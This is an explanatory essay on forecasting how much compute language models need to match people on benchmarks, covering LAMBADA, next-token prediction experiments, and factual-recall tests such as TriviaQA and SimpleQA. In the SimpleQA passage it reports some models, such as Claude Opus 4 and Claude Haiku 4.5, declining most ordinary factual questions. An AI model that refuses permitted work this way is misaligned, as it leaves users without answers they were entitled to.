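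Finnveden also compared the size of the models with estimates based on the brain. A human brain has roughly 200 trillion synapses, which are loosely comparable to parameters, and a model at five OOMs would have about 130 trillion parameters. Cotra's median estimate of the size of a model that could transform society was similar, which Finnveden took as some evidence that her median was about right. The evidence is weak, though, because her 80% range ran from 300 billion to 10¹⁸ parameters, and almost any result from the benchmarks would have fallen inside it.

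### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption in Finnveden's method is that a model's loss predicts its benchmark scores, regardless of how the model reached that loss. The method would fail if small models trained on a lot of text scored systematically higher or lower than large models trained on little text to the same loss. He was comfortable with the assumption because loss seemed to be an excellent predictor of scores, and he hoped that small deviations on single benchmarks would average out.

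Finnveden's forecast depends on extra text and extra parameters being about equally useful on average, though text may help more on some tasks and less on others. He had no models he could use to check this, because every reduction in loss between the eight GPT-3 models came from a larger model. In the forecast, a large share of the reduction comes from more text, with the number of tokens rising from 300 billion to 41 trillion at five OOMs.

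L(N, D) also has no term for the loss that no model can remove, so with enough parameters and text it predicts a loss of zero. The loss of 0.91 at six OOMs already corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of about 40%, compared with 18% for GPT-3, and nobody knew whether ordinary text is that predictable. Finnveden recognised that the loss must stop falling somewhere, but he suspected that benchmark scores would still improve with compute roughly as before, because they depend on how much of the avoidable loss remains.

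This is a reasonable guess, but it changes what the forecast relies on. If the loss flattens while scores keep rising, the original curve from loss to score no longer holds, and the forecast has to rely on a direct trend from compute to scores. Eight models with fairly steady trends in both loss and scores can't show which of the two relationships would hold.

The choice of scaling law matters less. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the constants in two slightly different ways, and the alternative set makes the compute requirements two to five times larger. Finnveden treated this as a lower bound on the uncertainty. GPT-3's training compute was also about six times what the formulas give for its loss, which he attributed to GPT-3 being small enough to need more than one pass. He expected this gap to disappear in larger models. If it persisted in full, the estimates would rise by about 0.8 orders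 of magnitude.

Even a factor of six is small compared with the range from three to six OOMs, which is a factor of a thousand. Most of that range has to come from the assumed curve between loss and score, because small changes in its shape greatly change the compute estimate near the maximum score. Finnveden warned that these extrapolations become much less reliable the further they go. He also thought models were unlikely to beat many of the benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase, so the most important forecasts relied on the longer, less reliable extrapolations.

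Epoch AI's later paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* follows the same two steps, estimating the loss from model size and training text and then fitting scores to the loss. It typically had tens of data points per task, but the researchers still preferred simple curves with few adjustable numbers. They also fitted their curves without the lowest-loss models and checked how well the curves predicted those models' scores. Finnveden could hardly have run a useful test of this kind with only eight models and a large gap between the top two.

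The forecast also requires a lot of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained a little over a trillion tokens by Finnveden's estimate. He counted about 4 trillion words in Google's scanned books and roughly another trillion spoken on YouTube. Emails and other private documents could add more if a company were willing to use them. He thought there were enough options to reach at least ten times Common Crawl, with enough economic interest. By his formulas, that would be enough for between three and four OOMs above GPT-3, while five to six OOMs would need roughly four to ten times that amount. He would have been surprised if useful text ran out completely, but he thought switching to poorer sources might make training up to ten times more expensive.

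The estimate of five to six OOMs assumes that developers keep training models much as OpenAI trained GPT-3. Finnveden did not expect this. He considered GPT-3's design fairly unoptimised and would not have been surprised if new designs or training methods had made models 10 to 100 times more compute-efficient within five years. That would lower the estimate by one or two OOMs, even if the benchmark curves stayed the same.

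## Can scaled models supply the missing word as well as people?

Finnveden's range of three to six orders of magnitude covers a group of benchmarks, and LAMBADA, the last-word test, should need less additional compute than most of them. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden suggests that GPT-3 did so well on such tasks because they closely resemble its training. How much less compute LAMBADA needs depends on how well people do, but in 2020 forecasters had no proper measurement of how well people predict words, either in LAMBADA or in ordinary text.

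### What LAMBADA tests

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, wanted a test that a model could not pass by looking only at the last few words. They took passages from unpublished novels, so that knowledge of famous books would not help. A typical passage has four or five sentences of context and then a sentence without its last word. In one, the narrator has a breakfast of buttered toast, fresh fruit and cold water, which "almost made up for the lack of coffee", and the model must supply the word "coffee".

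To find such passages, they first ran four simple language models over the novels and threw out every passage where any model gave the missing word a probability of 0.175% or more. Crowd workers then saw more than 200,000 of the remaining passages. One worker guessed the word from the whole passage, and if the guess was right, a second worker did the same. If both were right, up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed in the dataset only if all ten failed. About one passage in 25 survived, which left 10,022.

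In more than 80% of these passages, the missing word also appears earlier, and nearly half of the missing words are names. The task is therefore often to choose the right person or thing from those already mentioned, but a program that picks a random capitalised word from the passage is right only 7.3% of the time.

None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 scored above 0.1%. The best of them guessed 21.9% of final words in unselected passages from the same novels, so it was not a bad model for its time. People were bound to do well on the dataset, and Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that such models were bound to fail, since it contained only passages that similar models had failed on.

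### The scores, and a human figure without a source

GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, had 1.5 billion parameters. Its scores come from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which also lists a human score. The table gives accuracy and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words.

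| Model or group | Date | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, zero-shot | February 2019 | 63.2% | 8.6 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | May 2020 | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | May 2020 | 72.5% | 3.35 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | May 2020 | 86.4% | 1.92 |
| PaLM, few-shot | April 2022 | 89.7% | not given |
| People, according to OpenAI | February 2019 | "95%+" | "~1–2" |

GPT-3 gained 10 points from worked examples because they made the format of the task clear. Without examples, a model can't know that the answer must be the last word of the sentence, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions, and GPT-3 could tell from the examples that exactly one word was missing. The same format lowered the smallest version's score by almost 20 points, so some of the improvement with size on this test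 comes from larger models being better at picking up the format. A significant minority of LAMBADA also appeared in GPT-3's training text, although Brown and colleagues estimated that this made almost no difference to the score.

OpenAI gave no source for the human figures, and Paperno and colleagues never measured human accuracy on the finished dataset. The figures were probably an educated guess based on how workers selected the passages, but that process doesn't support a number as high as 95%. The first worker guessed the word in about 15% of passages, and the second worker guessed it in only a little over half of those. A third reader would probably do better on the passages that both had guessed, but nobody checked. GPT-3's few-shot score may already have been as good as a typical crowd worker's.

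### From LAMBADA to a factor of 2.2 million

In a forum discussion, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, used LAMBADA to estimate how far GPT-3 was from human-level prediction of text in general. It was the only benchmark he could find with a perplexity for GPT-2, GPT-3 and people. He thought the human perplexity was much closer to 1 than to 2, and concluded that GPT-3's error was still about twice a person's. He then assumed the same ratio for ordinary web text, which would give people a loss of about 0.86, half of GPT-3's 1.73.

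Under the compute law in the GPT-3 paper, halving the loss takes a little over six OOMs. Gwern's exact figure comes from solving for x, the factor by which compute has to grow from GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days:

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

The expression in brackets comes to about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, so x is about 2.2 million, or 6.3 OOMs. Gwern estimated that if the compute of the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach that level in about 2027, which he found a little unlikely. He also estimated that if developers instead waited for better hardware and algorithms to halve the cost every 16 months, it would fall from around $10 trillion in 2020 to $1 billion by 2038.

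The weakest step is the claim that GPT-3 made twice the human error, because the result is extremely sensitive to the human perplexity, a number given without a source. GPT-3's few-shot perplexity of 1.92 is a loss of 0.65. If the human perplexity was 2, the top of OpenAI's range, the human loss was 0.69 and GPT-3 had already reached human level. If it was 1.1, the human loss was 0.10, GPT-3's was nearly seven times as large, and the same formula puts human level 17 OOMs away.

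Finnveden thought this was a strange way to extrapolate. Gwern started from GPT-3's result on LAMBADA but assumed the loss would fall only as fast as it does on general text, when the LAMBADA loss was falling much faster. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the LAMBADA loss without worked examples dropped by about half, from 2.15 to 1.10, while the loss on general text dropped by about a quarter. Finnveden also objected that the human figure had no source, and that Gwern had ignored the point at around a trillion parameters where Kaplan's two scaling laws begin to disagree. That disagreement makes little difference here, since Finnveden's own formulas give about 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a loss of 0.86, compared with Gwern's 7 × 10²⁹.

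The summary that Finnveden preferred has two figures:

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-3 | Cost at Finnveden's 2020 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| progress on tasks like LAMBADA continues as before | about 10²⁷ | 3.5 | $4 billion |
| progress slows to the rate of general word prediction | about 10³⁰ | 6.5 | $4 trillion |

The target in both cases is the error rate of crowd workers. The figures differ by a factor of a thousand only because the assumed rates of improvement differ.

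PaLM's result is closer to the lower estimate. PaLM used 0.9 OOMs more compute than GPT-3 and had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with GPT-3's 13.6%. If errors kept falling at that rate, they would reach 5% at a little over three OOMs above GPT-3. This is only weak evidence for the 10²⁷ estimate, because the trend rests on two models from different companies and the 5% is OpenAI's guess at the human error rate. Grok 4's training compute, an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is already about half of 10²⁷.

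### Why the human level seemed so far away

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, Gwern argued that human-level prediction would be an important milestone. A model first learns easy patterns, such as spelling, punctuation and which words tend to occur together. The remaining patterns are harder to learn because they depend on logic, causes and what the people in a text know. If a model could predict the next character of any text as well as a person, he saw no way to deny that it understood the text.

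The essay puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, where a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 isn't directly comparable, because it uses the natural logarithm and is measured per token. In bits, it is 2.5 per token. At 4.5 characters per token, which is typical for web text, that is about 0.55 bits per character, which is better than the human figure. It is also below the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated around 1950 by having people guess the next letter of a book. The texts are different, so this does not prove that GPT-3 was ahead, but the older human estimates were no reason to think it was six orders of magnitude behind.

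Another estimate put human perplexity at 12 per word, compared with GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded, rather than predicting words. The researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak language models and extended it far beyond them to the rating of human text.

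### People and models in the same guessing game

Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them from the AI safety group Redwood Research, ran two experiments to compare people and language models directly. Both used OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. A journal published the work in 2024.

In the first experiment, 60 people played an online game for $30 an hour. They were staff and advisers of the group or members of a Facebook group for paid tasks. Each player saw the beginning of a web page, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the next token. They made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. An earlier version of the work, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gives 49% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, scored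 higher than every player.

The first guess is only part of what training rewards, but people can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. In the second experiment, 54 people therefore made 1,640 comparisons between two tokens, the true next token and one from the smallest version of GPT-2. For each comparison, they chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the true one.

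Comparisons like these are enough to work out the probability of the right token. Suppose that only three tokens could come next, and that people find the two wrong ones half and a quarter as likely as the right one. They must then be giving the right one a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. With 50,000 tokens, the sum is too long to ask about in full, so the researchers estimated it from a sample:

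h(y) ≈ 1 / average of [r(x, y) / g(x)]

Here h(y) is the probability people give to the true token y, r(x, y) is how many times more likely they consider a sampled token x than y, and g(x) is the probability GPT-2 gives to x. Dividing by g(x) corrects for GPT-2 producing some tokens much more often than others.

The players also knew that a model had generated the wrong token, which could have distorted their answers. A player who thought the model's text was indistinguishable from real text would have had to answer 50% every time. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore weighted the rewards so that players did best by giving the relative likelihood of the two tokens and ignoring where they came from.

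By this measure, people had a higher perplexity than both versions of GPT-2 tested (117 million and 345 million parameters). They even did worse than a two-layer model with 14 million parameters, trained for the study as a minimal example. The sampling method tends to make a predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit per token in tests on models, but the gap between people and models was much larger.

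Gwern's figure of 6.3 OOMs was therefore based on a wrong guess about human level. On ordinary web text, GPT-3 was already well past human level, as were models more than a thousand times smaller.

This also weakens the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, at least if human level means an average over ordinary text. The essay itself points out that understanding nothing about gendered pronouns and guessing "he" or "she" at random would raise a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model can easily make up for a few such failures by predicting names, stock phrases and punctuation better than people do. One participant in the forum discussion had already argued that if GPT-3 matched people's loss without their grasp of logic and causes, lowering the loss further would not guarantee that it gained that grasp.

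Unlike ordinary text, LAMBADA was filtered to keep passages whose missing word people could guess and remove those where simple models could guess it. A person can therefore be worse than a tiny model at predicting words on a random web page and still do better than a large model on LAMBADA.

### How far to trust the experiments

The players had very little practice compared with a language model, but Shlegeris and colleagues reply that practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%, around the average. Some of the players were Redwood's own staff and advisers, who were probably trying hard. The researchers accept that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. Five hours is not long to learn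 an unfamiliar game, so the human score could well be too low, but it would have to nearly double to reach GPT-3's.

Tokens are also an unnatural unit for people, who don't know how the software splits words. The website blocked invalid tokens, and the analysis left out the 6.3% of cases where players could not type the right answer, such as a line break. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from avoiding split words and how much from excluding rare names, which models predict better than people do. In the second experiment, the result held when they kept only whole words.

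The perplexity estimate has more serious problems. It assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and it penalizes people who are bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty. Some players found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues concede that the high human perplexity partly reflects poor calibration rather than poor prediction. As a check, they limited the models to the same 11 answers, and people still did worse. The result also conflicts, as the earlier version of the work acknowledges, with Shannon's estimate, which would give people a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token. Shannon's subjects were his wife and a colleague, who may have been better at the task or more practised.

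The first experiment is the stronger evidence because it doesn't require probabilities. Its result is also consistent with a 2022 neuroscience study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50 people predicted the words of a podcast correctly 28% of the time and GPT-2 did so 36% of the time.

People can do badly at this game without being worse than models at language. GPT-2 predicted better than people but wrote much less coherently. A predictor has to weigh all the plausible continuations, including differences in wording that don't affect the meaning, whereas a writer needs only one good continuation. The game therefore doesn't show how much compute a model needs to write like a person.

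### What reading times add

Psychologists can estimate how predictable a word is to people without asking them to guess it, because people read a word faster when they expect it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare these reading times with the probabilities from language models. In the earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022 this relationship reversed, and newer models matched reading times worse as they got better at predicting text. Oh and Linzen conclude that the models now predict words that readers do not expect.

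They attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than a reader to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. In one analysis, models were much less surprised than readers by such names, and the difference was greater for larger models. Oh and Linzen describe this evidence as preliminary because it is correlational. Still, the readers did not have to learn a game, think in tokens or state probabilities, so the main objections to the guessing experiments don't apply.

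Models also recall earlier text far more accurately than people do. When a passage is repeated, they assign its words probabilities close to one the second time, while people predict them much less accurately. This should help on LAMBADA too, where the missing word usually occurs earlier in the passage. A model has access to every earlier word, so part of its score may come from better recall rather than from following the story as a reader would.

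## Can scaled models answer factual questions from memory as well as people?

In closed-book question answering, a model earns a point for knowing that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, though such knowledge makes it a poor predictor of how people read. People rarely have to answer such questions from memory alone, because they can look up what they don't know. "Human level" could therefore mean what a person remembers or what a person can find.

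### The three tests in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues tested factual recall with three sets of questions. TriviaQA consists of questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote for trivia websites. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, which annotators answered from a Wikipedia article where they could. WebQuestions consists of questions taken from Google's search suggestions, which crowd workers answered from a public database of facts.

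None of the three benchmarks was published with a score for people answering from memory. The University of Washington team that built TriviaQA reported human performance of about 80%, but their participants had documents to read. An unaided person would probably do much worse, because the questions cover many subjects and most people know only a few well. GPT-3's 71% on TriviaQA was very likely already higher than a typical adult would score from memory. A person with a search engine is a harder standard to meet, and a more useful one for deciding whether a model can replace looking things up.

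The table shows few-shot accuracy for five of the eight GPT-3 models.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 13.2% | 24.8% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 21.0% | 33.5% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 29.9% | 41.5% |

Scores on every test rose with each increase in model size, without sudden jumps, and hippke read two of the three trends as straight lines. TriviaQA scores rose about 21 points per OOM of compute across the whole range, but 12 points per OOM between the two largest models. At the slower rate, gaining the 29 points needed to reach 100% would take about 2.4 more OOMs. Natural Questions scores rose about 8 points per OOM between the two largest models, and at that rate reaching 100% would take almost nine more OOMs.

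### What larger models scored

The next table adds later models, tested before any training as assistants. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. So their training compute is 6 × the parameters used per token × the number of training tokens.

| Model | Year | OOMs above GPT-3 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
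| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0 | 71.2% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 0.9 | 81.4% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 1.0 | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 2024 | 2.1 | 82.7% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.0 | 85.1% | not given |

PaLM used 0.9 OOMs more compute than GPT-3 and gained about 10 points on each test, so the 2020 trend continued at first. Llama 3 used another 1.2 OOMs and gained only one or two points. The comparison is rough because the testers used different prompts. The Llama 3 figures come from DeepSeek. Meta reports 91.8% for the same model on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, which is nine points higher than DeepSeek's figure. That gap is larger than any difference between PaLM and the later models in the table.

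Some of the remaining errors come from the answer keys. TriviaQA can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. A list can also be too generous, as when Italy is accepted for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The ceiling is even lower on Natural Questions. One annotator's short answers, written with the article in view, scored only 57.5 out of 100 against a key made from other annotators' answers, partly because they disagreed about whether the article contained an answer. Accuracy that stops near 40% on this test may therefore be due more to the key than to gaps in the models' knowledge. The scores alone can't show how many of the missing points are real gaps.

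### Why a model knows some facts and not others

A language model stores facts in its weights rather than in a separate database. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites studies that traced individual facts to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These layers work somewhat like a lookup table, in which a pattern such as "Dante's birthplace" retrieves "Florence". Each mention of Dante's birthplace in the training text makes "Florence" only slightly more probable in that context, so a model should know common facts much better than rare ones.

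Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often the facts behind quiz questions appeared in the training text. They used software to find the names of people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it contained both the main name in the question and the one in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. Of 300 such documents checked by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. The counts are therefore too high, but they are still accurate enough to distinguish a fact with ten mentions from one with ten thousand.

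Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had ten thousand. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the full BLOOM was also over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters. TriviaQA often tests facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, which helps explain why scores on it rose so easily.

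Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Human raters who could read the relevant text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, 100 from each band of document counts. This removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents and barely changed on those that had lost few.

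The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain the large drop on common facts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the documents themselves matter, although on the rarest questions both models did so badly that accuracy could not fall much.

### The size needed for rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues then asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size for the BLOOM family. A straight line fitted the points very closely, and extending it to human accuracy gave a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters. The paper's introduction gives a smaller figure as an example, 10¹⁵ parameters for competitive accuracy on such questions. The required size varied between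 datasets and model families.

These sizes are 3.8 and 6.8 OOMs more parameters than BLOOM has. Training compute would grow by the same factors if the amount of training text stayed fixed. Under Hoffmann's rule, the text would grow with the model, and compute would rise by 7.5 to 13.5 OOMs. The human accuracy in this extrapolation again comes from people who had the text in front of them, so it measures how well people find answers rather than recall them.

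More text would not help much either, according to Kandpal and colleagues, who expected only small gains from a fivefold increase. They ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five separate collections. The rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was also less accurate on obscure subjects than on well-known ones, and that it correctly answered only 48% of general questions even about the best-known group. Average scores can hide the weakness on obscure subjects. A 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, concludes that scaling has improved typical performance, but failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts.

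### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

A model could miss rare facts because it lacks the capacity to store them or because it has not seen them often enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured capacity by training models on controlled sets of facts, each in a form such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and calculating how many bits of information the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

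Specifying the year of an event from the past 500 years takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. A model that stored only such years could therefore hold roughly 1.6 billion of them in 14 billion bits. GPT-3 is 25 times larger than this model, so lack of storage capacity can hardly be the main reason it answered more than a quarter of TriviaQA questions incorrectly.

Too little repetition explains the failures on rare facts better than limited capacity does. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarizes this work as finding a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appear 100 times. The rare questions in the BLOOM extrapolation each had fewer than 100 relevant documents, and only about a third of those would have stated the answer. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia just 3.4 times, so the model was unlikely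 to learn a fact that appeared in one article and almost nowhere else, however much capacity it had.

Repeating the text more often is possible, but covering everything this way would take a lot of compute. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size. Li reports the paper's estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata contains only some of the facts that people have published.

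Li's own work suggests that newer training methods have not reduced the number of parameters a model needs to recall facts. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Other researchers have found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed that trend, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

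The result fits the idea that a model can't work out a name or date from other facts and has to store each one separately. But the relation with size is strong partly because Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which was bound to favour stronger models. This filter is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, also found a strong relation between size and accuracy among open models on a separate knowledge test.

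If the number of facts a model knows depends mainly on its parameter count, training compute is a poor measure of its knowledge. A mixture-of-experts model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and Li found that the total number predicted knowledge better than the number used per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It matched Llama 3 on TriviaQA with less than a tenth of the training compute, although better training text could also have contributed.

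### SimpleQA and the obscure questions

By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions no longer separated the best models, and OpenAI built a harder test called SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes the test, which has 4,326 questions with short answers. One question is which American TV station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (the answer is KVOS-TV). Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then had to find the same answer as the question writer independently.

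SimpleQA also has something close to a score for people with a search engine. A third person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, citing sources, and the automatic grader marked 94.4% as right. Wei and colleagues read the other 56 answers and found that 15 were correct and 13 were the person's mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question also required a month. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, which puts the ceiling at about 97%. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the same exhibition in two different years. The human score is somewhat inflated because the dataset kept only questions on which two earlier people had agreed.

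Keeping only the hardest questions in a test raises the share of bad ones, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google faced this problem in *SimpleQA Verified*, when they cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and tended to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong. They then discarded 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Removing these and allowing a margin for numerical answers raised the combined score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all three models could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6.

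The table shows results from September 2025 for models without search.

| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 3.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% |

Claude Opus 4 has the lowest accuracy here and by far the fewest wrong answers. It was right on 54% of the questions it attempted, about the same as GPT-5, but this doesn't show how many of the questions it skipped it could have answered. *SimpleQA Verified* reports the same problem in Epoch AI's own runs, where Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Declined answers fell from 15% on average to under 1%, so accuracy now depends much less on how often a model declines. The new scores do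 not show whether a model would say it doesn't know an answer in ordinary use.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a score of 74% for that model and 94% for the best model tested, which it does not name. The top score is about what the person with sources scored on the original SimpleQA, and the verified set leans towards harder questions. It would be the strongest evidence that scaled models can match a person with a search engine, if the model had not trained on the test questions. But the questions and answers have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI suspects that at least one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, trained on them. Half of the 2,104 recall questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) are private for similar reasons.

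Scores are lower on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions in six fields, which Artificial Analysis generated automatically from academic and industry sources. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to +100. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 54. A model that answered every question would need to get 77% right to score 54.

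### Why the extrapolation for rare facts was too pessimistic

Even a score of 74% on SimpleQA Verified is hard to reconcile with a forecast that rare facts need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ parameters. Li roughly estimates that several of the leading closed models have more parameters than the largest open one, which has 1.6 trillion, but far fewer than 10¹⁵. However, the forecast was based on a different test, and nobody has counted how many documents in these models' training text are relevant to SimpleQA's questions. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, so many of the facts are obscure but easy for a developer to include in the training text. Developers can also train a model on the best sources many times, which Kandpal and colleagues themselves proposed as an alternative to larger models.

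Fitting a straight line was probably a mistake as well. In Li's data, accuracy at a single level of obscurity follows an S-curve as models grow, and only the average over all seven levels looks straight. Kandpal and colleagues fitted their line only to rare questions, and the BLOOM models may all have been on the lower, flatter part of the curve. A line through that part would badly overestimate the model size needed for high accuracy, even though it fits the existing points almost perfectly.

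### Looking the answer up

The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave small open models the right 300-word passage from Wikipedia, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on questions about rare facts. Adding three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, although the search found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search.

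Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, are less accurate than this. The startup Oumi tested them on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives their accuracy as 85% with the Gemini 2 model and 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. In one case, the software found the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. The linked pages failed to fully support 56% of the correct answers after the upgrade, up from 37% before. Google called the study flawed, and Oumi used an AI model to check the answers, which can make mistakes.

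For rare facts, retrieval still takes much less compute than recall from memory. A model with 20 billion parameters needs around 1.7 × 10¹³ operations to read a 300-word passage (about 430 tokens). A model with 10¹⁸ parameters would need about 100,000 times as many to process a single token, and training it would take some 1.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP even on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The true requirement is probably far lower, but no amount of compute would supply a fact that changed after the training text was collected.

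On the widely repeated facts in TriviaQA, models trained with an order of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 scored about as well as people who had documents to read. Larger models will keep learning additional obscure facts, but a developer who only needs the right answers can get them from a small model with a good search index. Recalling obscure facts from memory is worth the extra compute mainly where a model can't search or where the delay from searching matters.

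## Why did inference questions written to fool models look so much harder?

A search engine helps little with natural language inference, because the passage is already in the prompt and the model only has to judge what follows from it. GPT-3 did worse on Adversarial NLI (ANLI) than on any other group of benchmarks, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fits no curve to it. The ANLI test sets contain only questions that an earlier language model got wrong. HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, was also made difficult by using an earlier model's mistakes, yet GPT-4 came within a point of the human score on it.

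### Filtering machine-written answers

A multiple-choice test needs wrong answers, and the people who write them fall into habits that a model can learn to recognise. Adversarial filtering is meant to remove these clues. Software generates far more wrong answers than the test needs, and researchers keep those that a chosen model can't easily tell from the right answer.

*SWAG* (2018) describes an early use of the method on questions about what happens next in a video. Its filter was a set of simple models that used stylistic features, such as the length of an ending. Their accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance during filtering. People scored 88% on the finished test and the best model scored under 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%.

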